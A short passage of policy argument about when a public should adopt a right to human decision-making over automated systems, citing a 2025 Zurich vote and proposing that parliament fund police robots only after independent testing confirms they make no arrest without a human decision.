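The public may be least interested in protection when it has the most power to demand it. Zurich's voters rejected even the mild version of the right in 2025, when the canton still needed all of them as workers and taxpayers. They had little reason to hurry, and they could fairly object that nobody knew which decisions machines would come to make well. However, if a country waits even a year too long, nobody may be able to enforce the right. Adopting it ten years too early would mean putting up with some slow or mistaken decisions, but the country could still change its mind.

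A state automates in stages and needs money and laws for each one, so voters don't have to settle everything at once. Parliament could refuse to pay for police robots until independent testers had confirmed that the robots wouldn't make an arrest without a human decision, and until the court held one of the keys to their software. Parliament can safely insist on this while human officers are still doing the job. Once the robots have replaced them, the government can threaten to leave the streets unpoliced if parliament asks for changes.
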